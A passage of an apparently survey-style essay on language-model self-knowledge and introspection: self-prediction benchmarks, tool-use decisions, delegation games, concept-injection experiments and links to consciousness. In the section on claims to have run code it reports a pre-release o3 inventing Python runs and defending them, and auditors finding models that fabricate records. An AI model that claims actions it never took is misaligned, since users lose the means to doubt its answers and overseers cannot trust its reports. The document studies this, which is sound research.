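In the word-association test, a model listed five words related to a target word. In another session, it had to say which of a set of options had been in its list. The best model, o4-mini, judged 63% of the options correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Models said that far too many of the options had been in their lists. Since most had not, a model that always answered "no" would also have beaten 50%, so even the best result is weak evidence of self-prediction.

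In a test of refusals, each model predicted whether it would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some about crime or danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Replies in the wrong format counted as errors, but when nearly all the models made a mistake, they had usually predicted a refusal and then answered. The models seem to have described a stricter policy than they followed.

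In the last test, which is closest to the capability boundary, Ezra and colleagues asked a model to rank four multiple-choice questions, shown with their answers, from easiest to hardest for itself. They counted a question as harder if the model got it wrong, and ordered the rest by the number of tokens it used. Reasoning models answered 88.2% of the questions correctly, against 80.1% for comparable models without reasoning, but both groups put about the same share of question pairs in the right order (68.3% and 68.7%).

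This test mostly measures whether a model can predict the length of its answers. If a model gets 88% of the questions right and its errors are spread evenly, both answers are correct in about 78% of pairs, where only the token count decides the order. Length does matter under the cost rule, but a model could order most pairs correctly without knowing which questions it would get wrong.

Ezra and colleagues see a fundamental limitation in these results. For a model with tools, the limitation is partly practical, because a harness could let the model send the same question to ten fresh copies of itself and compare the answers. Cheng and colleagues used a similar method to label which questions needed a tool. The model would then have a measurement of its ability instead of a poor prediction, though this would usually take more compute than calling the calculator.

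### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) widened the set of predictions to nine. For example, a model predicts how likely it is to answer correctly, how often its code will have a certain feature, and whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer. The researchers then run the model on the prompts and compare its predictions with what it does.

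In one example, Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem whose answer is 623. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When shown both versions and asked whether the edit would change their answer, both models predicted that it would not.

Claude Opus 4.7 also misjudged which part of a prompt had influenced its answer. The prompt asked how many hours two people need to finish a 360-piece puzzle, and told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. The model ignored that instruction and correctly answered 1 hour in all five runs. When asked which part of the prompt had affected its answer most, it chose the instruction it had ignored. Removing that instruction changed none of the answers, while removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five, mostly to 60.

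To score these predictions, Zeng and colleagues subtract what a simple rule would achieve:

skill = model's score − score of the simple rule.

The rule uses only the model's overall behaviour. If edits change a model's answers 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" scores 0.95. A model that also scores 0.95 has a skill of 0. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of 18 models, at 0.147.

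The paper compares this with a ceiling of 1, which is too high. A perfect predictor's skill is 1 minus the simple rule's score, and the rule scores at least 0.5 on yes-or-no questions, a third on three-option questions, and 0.75 on probabilities under the paper's squared-error scoring. Averaged over the nine tasks, perfect self-prediction would therefore score at most about 0.54. The best model's score is more than a quarter of that maximum but still far below it.

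Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three open models to predict their own recorded behaviour, and all three improved on questions from datasets outside the training data. This training didn't clearly give the models special access to themselves. After training, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could, though in another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, self-prediction had some advantage. As with the probes, much of the information that helps with prediction seems to be about questions and language models in general.

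### Scores for self-awareness

Broader benchmarks can make models' self-knowledge look better or worse than it is. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities grouped under metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest. On a smaller set that people could also take, the best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9, while twelve engineers averaged 66.7. Most models did markedly worse than people on metacognition and self-awareness.

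Only a few of the 15 tests concern a model's own abilities. Others test whether it understands other people's beliefs, knows social customs, or names the same favourite ice cream flavour ten times in a row. A high overall score is therefore not evidence that a model knows when it needs a tool.

In one of the two more relevant tests, the model answers a hard science or expert-level question, then says yes or no to whether it thinks it knows how to solve it. It scores a point for saying yes after a right answer or no after a wrong one. A model that gets most of these questions wrong can therefore do well by always saying no, just as a constant answer can do well on Park and colleagues' trivia.

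The other test measures calibration. It sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. This average is the expected calibration error (ECE), and the score is 1 − ECE. A model that always states the same confidence can get a perfect score here too, as long as that confidence equals its overall accuracy. Both tests also measure how well a model judges an answer it has already given, whereas it often has to decide whether to call a tool before it answers.

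The *MIRROR* benchmark (Wang, 2026) has 16 models express confidence in five ways: betting points, declining to answer, choosing between an easy and a hard question, handing the question to a tool or a person, and using hedging language in an ordinary reply. It covers 5,000 questions in eight subject areas.

The models did worst at predicting their performance on tasks that combine two areas. On 112 such tasks, every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none got more than 54% right. As in long procedures, the chances of success multiply, so a model with a 70% chance of success at each of two independent skills has only a 49% chance of succeeding at both. The models may have based their confidence in the combined task on their confidence in its parts, without allowing for this. A model that makes this mistake will tend to underuse code on tasks with many steps.

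Wang also tested whether self-knowledge affects decisions. Each task had two parts from different subject areas. The main measure was the confident failure rate, the share of parts from a model's weak areas that it attempted alone and got wrong. The rate averaged 60.0%, and telling models their own scores in each area didn't reduce it significantly. When outside software used those scores to decide which parts the model could attempt alone, the rate fell to 14.3%.

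Wang concludes that outside control works better than improved self-knowledge. But the comparison favours outside control by design, because handing over a part never counts as a failure. Software that handed over everything would have a failure rate of zero, even if the model could have solved most of the parts itself. Some figures are also uncertain, since the text gives 93.7% as the highest rate for a model without its scores, while the paper's table lists 100% for DeepSeek-V3. The more useful finding is that models changed their behaviour little when told where they were weak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did become more selective in the contract experiment, but it had just seen its own programs fail.

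### How a model says it did a sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it reached an answer with what happened inside the model. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation and traced which internal features influenced the answer.

For 36 + 59, the researchers found parallel pathways in the model. One estimated the rough size of the sum. Another computed the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

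The explanation is a correct way to do the sum, and its first step resembles the last-digit pathway, but the model had not carried a 1 in the way it described. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people write, while training shaped the pathways that do the addition without anyone describing them. A model could therefore get better at sums without changing how it explains its method.

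The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude uses separate, unconnected mechanisms to recall that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If the mechanisms for doing a task and describing it can also be this separate, a model's statement that it can't multiply large numbers may depend little on whether it can.

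The addition example covers only one small model's account of one kind of sum, and the tracing method is an approximation. The model also gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer, whereas reasoning written before an answer can be part of the calculation.

### Claims to have run code

A model's explanation can also mention a tool that the model never used. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often made up actions it said it had taken for users. The model had no code tool in these tests, but it claimed to have run Python, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. It often defended such claims when users questioned them.

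Transluce discusses one possible cause that is specific to reasoning models. The software removed o3's hidden reasoning from the context after each reply. If a user then asked how o3 had found a number, the context contained the number but not the steps that led to it, so o3 had to produce a plausible explanation. It was likely to say that it had run code, because programmers who report a computed result usually have.

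Falsely claiming to have used a tool is a different failure from not using one when it is needed, though the two can occur together. A model that guesses the product of two long numbers has chosen a poor method. If it also says that it checked the product in Python, the user loses the main reason to doubt the answer.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses on conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, down from 4.8% for o3. These figures give only a rough idea of how often models invent tool calls, since they include other kinds of deception and both models are now old.

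OpenAI's automated auditors still find models that fabricate records without telling the user, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The auditors use a lot of computing power to search for failures, so their findings show that this can happen but not how often it does in normal use.

A model's claims about its tool use are easy to check, because the harness can log every call and a developer can compare the log with the claims. No such log exists for a model's claim about how it added two numbers without a tool.

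## What tool choice shows about self-awareness

A tool call doesn't by itself show that a model knows its limits, because a log records the call but not the reason for it. When a model sends 483,917 × 652,408 to an interpreter, it may have registered that its own answer would probably be wrong, or it may just have a habit of using code for long numbers.

### Five explanations for one call

The table starts with the explanation that assumes least about the model. The last column gives evidence that would favour each explanation over the one above it.

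| Explanation | Why the model calls the tool | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A cue in the text, such as long numbers, triggers a call | The call itself is enough |
| Estimate of difficulty | The question seems hard | Calls follow difficulty even when the usual cue is misleading |
| Estimate of its own reliability | This particular model would probably fail | Calls match this model's failures where other models succeed, and change when its ability changes |
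| Introspection | Its current internal state signals a doubtful answer | Altering that state, with the text unchanged, alters the decision |
| Self-awareness in a fuller sense | It represents itself as something that has this limit, perhaps consciously | The same self-assessment guides many kinds of decision; no agreed test exists for consciousness |

The length of the numbers in a problem doesn't always match its difficulty. Multiplying 3,000,000 by 2,000,000 is easy, even though both numbers have seven digits, while a long chain of one-digit additions is hard for small models. A model that used code only for problems with long numbers would use it for the multiplication but not for the additions.

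It is harder to tell whether an estimate reflects the difficulty of the question or the model's own reliability, because models tend to fail on the same questions. This was also the problem with the probes.

A model can have accurate information about its own limits without introspection. People know their blood type from a lab test. A model could have learned that it is bad at long division from its training, or from a record of its past results in the prompt. Introspection requires what philosophers call *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, but other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a physiological measurement.

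The same paper describes how a language model, after writing a sentence, can correctly report its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. This is probably not introspection, because a model asked to write a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, which anyone could guess from the request. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a finding that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict that of other models. The review concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

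### Tests that let an animal opt out

Psychologists studying animals faced this problem long before language model researchers did. They can't ask a monkey how sure it is, so they let it decline a test.

In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001), Robert Hampton showed monkeys an image and later tested whether they could pick it out from several. On most trials, the monkeys first chose between taking the test, which earned a favourite food if they were right, and declining it for a food they liked less but were sure to get. On the rest, they had to take the test. They were more accurate on the tests they had chosen to take, and they declined more often when Hampton had shown them no image at all.

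In another common design, an animal judges whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse, and it can skip the trial. Animals skip mostly when the pattern is close to the boundary between dense and sparse. An animal that felt uncertain would do this, but associative learning predicts it too. The animal has earned the fewest rewards from patterns near the boundary, so it may have learned to press "skip" when it sees one. In 2008 the philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed another explanation that doesn't require self-awareness, in which a weak belief about the dots produces a weak urge to respond, and the animal never represents the belief as weak.

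Hampton's design answers part of the associative objection. The monkeys chose before the test images appeared, so they had no test stimulus to associate with declining. Other researchers delayed feedback so that animals could not learn which patterns brought poor rewards, or checked whether skipping carried over to new tasks. These methods don't rule out every simple cue, and they don't answer Carruthers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) says that progress in the animal debate eventually required neural evidence alongside behaviour, and cites work on rats by Kepecs and others. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes this kind of experiment. A rat goes left or right depending on which odour dominates a mixture, then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial. Researchers use how long it is willing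 to wait as a measure of its confidence, which they can compare with the activity of its brain cells.

The associative objection is stronger for language models than for monkeys, because models have read a great deal about which questions are hard. But researchers can record and change all of a model's activations, which they can't do with every neuron in a rat's brain.

### The Delegate Game

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) turned the opt-out test into a game for 17 language models. In the game, a model can either answer a question or hand it to someone else, which is close to deciding whether to use a tool.

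Each model first answered hard science questions and obscure trivia, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form, with no way to opt out. This measured its baseline accuracy. In the game, the prompt contained a made-up history of 50 other questions, with the model's own answers and a note of which ones its teammate had got right. The model then saw a new question and either answered it or passed it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. Passing carries no penalty, so the model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is below the teammate's. For example, if the teammate gets 40% right, the model should answer a question it has a 60% chance of getting right and delegate one where its chance is 20%.

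Ackerman measured whether the models chose to answer the questions they had got right at baseline, using partial correlations to remove the influence of obvious cues. A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related after taking out whatever other variables can predict. Here those variables included question length, topic, the share of characters that were not letters and, for the science questions, difficulty as rated by people. For some models, they also included the model's own guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

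Many models still showed a positive relationship, and newer ones tended to do better. The highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the variation that the other variables leave unexplained. Few models showed this relationship on all four sets.

Part of the weakness comes from the measure, since a model can be confident and wrong. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the answer options at baseline. This is a more direct sign of uncertainty and predicted delegation better, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

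The models were poor at turning this information into points. A player that couldn't tell which questions it knew could still match the better of itself and its teammate by comparing their overall accuracy, then always answering or always delegating. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat that standard, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on trivia, and most teams fell well short of it. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Several also misread a cue by delegating more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same abilities, attributes some of the differences between models to how readily each one answers.

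An objection much like Carruthers's applies to this game. If the model has to output one letter, the letter for "delegate" competes with the letters for the answers. When none of the answers has a high probability, the model could output "delegate" by default, without any judgement about uncertainty. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which selected models first output only whether they would answer, and gave the answer later. The effect shrank but generally remained.

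Ackerman cautions that surface cues may have survived the controls, and that training may have taught some models which types of question they are bad at. Another limitation is that the controls account for how hard a question is for people, but not for other language models. The game therefore doesn't separate a model's estimate of its own reliability from an estimate of what language models generally get wrong.

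### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from its baseline test with its old answer hidden. It is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to work out which answer it would have given and then choose another.

Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the message said that the response had been "lost in transmission". The score is

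(*s* − *n*) / (1 − *n*),

where *s* is the share of answers that the model changes when it is told to choose differently, and *n* is the share it changes with the neutral message. If a model changes 60% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version, it scores (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. That is about as well as any model did.

A model could change an answer without predicting what it was, by choosing at random, picking something implausible or adding noise to its decision. Ackerman tested for each strategy. A model that chose at random would do no better than chance on questions it had originally got wrong, and one that picked implausible options wouldn't favour its second choice from the baseline. Noise would spread the model's probabilities more evenly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that ruled out all three strategies on both multiple-choice sets.

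The model might also use a fourth strategy, guessing what a typical answerer would have said and avoiding that. Language models often give the same answers, so this would work fairly well even if the model knew nothing about itself. Asking each model to avoid a different model's hidden answer would test this.

The models also differed from people in when they succeeded. A person who could rehearse an answer would find it easiest to avoid when they were sure of it, but the models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at baseline. Ackerman concludes that the models seem at least to be simulating themselves in a different way from people, and calls the overall evidence limited and dependent on context.

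### Whose reliability does the model estimate?

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared models with each other, which Ackerman's games do not do. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and then had them answer. For every pair of models, they checked whether the model that expressed more confidence on a question also did better on it. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if higher confidence always goes with better performance and 0 if the two are unrelated.

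The average τ was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.072 on mathematics. The small effect on general knowledge disappeared in comparisons between models with similar overall accuracy. A model's confidence therefore contained almost no information about what it could do that a comparable model could not.

They also had a few models judge each question 20 times. GPT-4o's judgements predicted its own success on mathematics with an AUROC of 0.63, while the average judgement of all the models predicted GPT-4o's success with 0.74. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the figures were 0.62 and 0.75. The average has an advantage because it smooths out the quirks of individual models, but if GPT-4o had much private information about its limits, its own judgement should have offset some of that advantage.

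The effect did survive in mathematics among models of similar accuracy, but mainly in pairs that combined a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one. The reasoning models had often solved the problem before answering whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as the self-knowledge they were looking for, because it came from attempting the problem. For tool use, attempting a problem is still a good way to find out whether it needs a program, if the attempt takes little compute and the model can detect when it has failed.

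The main limitation is that Moran and Whiting recorded only a single yes or no for most questions. Sun and colleagues' comparison of signals showed that the probability behind a model's answer can contain information that the yes or no leaves out. Ashuach and colleagues also found a small model-specific signal for facts using probes. The present evidence suggests that models know a good deal about which questions are hard for language models in general, but there is very little evidence that a model knows which are hard for it in particular.

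### Changing the model's confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested introspection, the next explanation in the table, more directly. Its first experiment was very like Hampton's. GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option trivia questions and got 63.7% right. When it could also abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

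So GPT-4o, like the monkeys, was more accurate on the questions it chose to answer. But the improvement was modest. The model had answered 637 questions correctly in the first round and attempted only 434 in the second, so perfect selection would have brought its accuracy close to 100%. The prompt also falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, which gave the model a reason to abstain unrelated to its knowledge.

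GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question did, with difficulty measured by GPT-4o's own average accuracy over 20 runs. This comparison doesn't show whether the confidence was specific to GPT-4o, so it doesn't settle whether the model was assessing itself or estimating how hard the question was.

In the causal test, researchers steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B along a direction for high or low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The wording of the questions stayed the same, so an internal state must have changed the decision.

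What that state represents is less certain. Kumaran and colleagues found the direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions on which it preferred it only weakly, so the direction mixes readiness to abstain with confidence in an answer. A further analysis attributed two thirds of the steering effect to a shift in confidence, but the measure of confidence included the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the same as the outcome. A direction found using questions with no option to abstain would be cleaner. If steering along it still changed how often the model abstained or called a tool, that would be much better evidence that the model uses its confidence to make those choices.

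A model's confidence also doesn't always match its accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues found that models' stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities, but it predicted correctness less well. Lu's probes showed the same gap between what a model believes and what is true.

### Injecting a concept

The most direct tests of introspection put something into the model's activations and ask whether the model notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations. To make the thought, he recorded the activations for a concept such as bread, subtracted those for neutral text, and added the difference while the model read the question. On some trials he added nothing.

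The model sometimes reported an injection correctly and named the concept. In one case, where the concept was text in capital letters, it reported the injection before its own reply could have revealed the concept, so it was not just reading back what it had written. Lindsey described the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table gives each model's highest detection and naming rates across the layers they tried. The two rates did not always come from the same layer.

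| Model | Detected an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then fill in a likely word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people often give confident but invented reasons for their behaviour.

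Injection can also make a model say yes to things that can't be true. At one setting, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect, though it probably explains some of it.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect changes to their activations specifically or anything unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these trials as injections. Even when the researchers added prompt manipulation as a possible answer, the models could not reliably distinguish it from injection.

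The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the models lack access to their states. A strange prompt changes a model's activations, so a model could detect a real change and be wrong about its source. Singh and colleagues accept this, and say that success in the original test cannot by itself establish introspection in the strong sense.

In their strong sense, introspection requires both privileged access and that the model represent something about its own states, such as that its answer was a guess. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but few people would call it introspection.

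*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that normally produce the answer "no". This mechanism is more complicated than a single direction that makes the model say yes, and it was absent before the model's later training. It causally links an internal state to a report, but it works much like an alarm, so it doesn't settle whether the model represents its own states in Singh and colleagues' sense.

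A model's denial is weak evidence that it has no access to its inner states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, its detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a document containing arguments that AI introspection is possible. Its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. Models may report less than they can detect because training has taught them to deny having inner states.

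The latest results suggest that some versions of the task are easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one. The finished base model, which had no chat training, got 89.6% right, and a linear probe on its activations got 99.1%. But a probe also got 37.2% right on the untrained network, whose weights were still random, where guessing would get 11.1%. The alteration leaves a trace that spreads through the network and is easy to read, so a model can learn to report it without any general ability to inspect itself. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on which layer was altered, falling from 89.6% at layer 0 to 37.7% at layer 6.

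None of these experiments tests whether a model can detect its own doubt about a calculation. In Rubin and colleagues' main test, the injected vector was four times as large as a typical activation, and nothing like it occurs in ordinary use. A model might notice a disturbance of that size but miss the faint difference between a multiplication problem it can solve and one it can't.

### "It failed to use code, so it has no self-awareness"

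People, too, misjudge when they need help. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, review research on how people use physical actions and objects to reduce mental work, such as by writing a list instead of memorising it. They argue that people decide whether to do this based partly on beliefs about their own abilities, and that these beliefs are often wrong.

Walsh and Anderson (2009), in *The Strategic Nature of Changing Your Mind*, gave people multiplication problems to solve in their heads or with an on-screen calculator, and tracked their mouse movements. People often started towards one option and then switched to the other. Walsh and Anderson attribute this to a quick first judgement followed by a more considered one. A language model that answers immediately makes only the quick judgement, but written reasoning can give it a chance to reconsider.

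In later experiments by Gilbert and others, people could earn more for each item they remembered without a reminder. They chose reminders more often than was best for their earnings, and tended to underrate their memories. In a model, this would be called overusing the tool. We wouldn't conclude from this that these people lacked self-awareness, so a poor decision about a tool isn't enough to show that a model lacks it.

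A model can fail to call a tool for reasons other than misjudging its need for one. It may not have thought of an algorithm, or its instructions may have discouraged tools. When Llama models wrote that they would use a tool but then produced no valid call, they had not misjudged their need for it.

A narrower version of the argument is sound. If a model has a free, reliable tool but keeps answering directly on a kind of problem it usually gets wrong, then either it isn't monitoring its reliability on those problems or the monitoring doesn't affect what it does. This is evidence about one ability in one area, and little evidence about self-knowledge in general, just as a person's bad memory for names is little evidence of whether they know who they are.

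Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, makes a more ambitious argument from failures like these. When Zhang asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, it answered that 9.11 was larger. Yet it could correctly explain how to compare decimals, and it got the right answer when it used the same two numbers as an example. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and argues that a model learns to describe a procedure and to carry it out as separate patterns, with nothing that makes the description guide the execution.

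According to Zhang, a language model's network can only approximate exact operations such as multiplication, so the model needs workarounds such as written steps or tools. But the model must recognise when to use each workaround, and Zhang argues that current architectures fundamentally lack this metacognitive ability.

The separation between describing and doing is well supported. It fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's textbook account of a sum it had done differently. The claim about architecture is harder to defend. Leading models now get 20-digit products right by reasoning in writing. This doesn't directly refute Zhang's analysis, which sets aside models with tools or explicit reasoning, but it does show how much the same basic architecture can do with one of the workarounds. Ackerman's models also share that architecture, and their decisions did track their uncertainty to some extent. It would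 be more accurate to call the ability weak and unreliable than missing.

Even if the models have only learned an association, that wouldn't rule out metacognition, because much of human metacognition also relies on learned cues. Singh and colleagues cite Koriat's 1997 work, in which people's apparent insight into their own memory can come from cues such as how familiar something feels.

What triggers the association matters more. A model may have learned to use code when it sees long numbers, which is a response to the text, or when its own processing produces several competing answers. The second could reasonably be called monitoring, even if training produced it. It would still fall short of introspection in Singh and colleagues' strong sense, because the model might not represent itself as uncertain.

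### "It used code, so it knows itself"

This argument fails whenever the model calls a tool out of habit, as when GPT-3.5 wrote code for every multiplication, or when something outside the model made the choice, as with CodeSteer. A correct call is evidence of self-knowledge only if the model would have behaved differently had its own reliability been different, which is what the changed-ability test would examine.

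A better reason to care about self-knowledge is that good tool use requires it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model with a search engine still needs to know what it doesn't know. It has to decide when to search and how much to trust a result that contradicts its own belief. They call awareness of uncertainty the "control layer" for tools.

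Models probably can't tell their true answers from their false ones well enough to eliminate errors. In published work on factual questions, confidence signals typically separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

Yona and colleagues therefore propose a more modest goal, *faithful uncertainty*, meaning that a model's wording matches its internal state. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. A model might achieve this even if it can't tell whether the answer is true. It would still make errors that it would repeat with confidence. Yona and colleagues call these honest mistakes and say that only more knowledge can fix them.

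For tool use, losing correct answers is less serious than the simulation suggests. An unsure model can call a tool instead of giving up, so it loses only the time and money the call takes. Under the cost rule, weak self-knowledge does the most damage when tools are slow, expensive or unreliable. Honest mistakes are a bigger problem because a model that is confidently wrong has no reason to check its answer.

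Faithful uncertainty also doesn't require introspection. If outside software compared a model's repeated answers, the combined system could act on the model's uncertainty even if the model had no access to it. Yona and colleagues want models to do this themselves, which would take less computation and would work in ordinary conversation. They argue for it because it would be useful, and they make no claim about consciousness.

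### Why consciousness is a further question

Ackerman cites surveys in which 20% to 30% of users believe that language models are already sentient. Much of this impression comes from models' descriptions of themselves. For example, the output "I wasn't sure, so I checked" sounds like a person reporting a feeling of doubt.

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished *phenomenal consciousness*, which is having experiences, from *access consciousness*, which is having information available for reasoning and controlling behavior. A model that used its uncertainty to decide when to run code would have something like access to that information. Concluding that the uncertainty felt like anything to the model would be a further step. Ackerman makes the same distinction, noting that self-awareness and experience occur together in people but are not necessarily the same thing.

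According to David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about being in that state. If that is right, evidence of introspection in a model would bear on whether it is conscious. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge this but take no position on whether their results are the right kind of evidence. A model that notices something odd and says "apple" has at best a very limited thought about its own state.

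Other philosophers give introspection a smaller role even in people. Carruthers argues that we learn about our own minds largely the way we learn about other people's, by interpreting what we do and say. On that view, even without privileged access, a model that worked out its limits from a record of its mistakes would know itself in much the same way we do. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes the same disagreement, with some researchers tying introspection closely to consciousness and others calling it an elaborate illusion.

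We can't use tool choice to tell which of these theories is right, because they can all be consistent with every call a model makes and still differ on whether it has experiences. The model's own reports don't help much either. When Scientific American asked about Claude's descriptions of its conscious experience, Lindsey guessed that "more likely than not, it's making stuff up", but added that researchers are starting to be able to test this.
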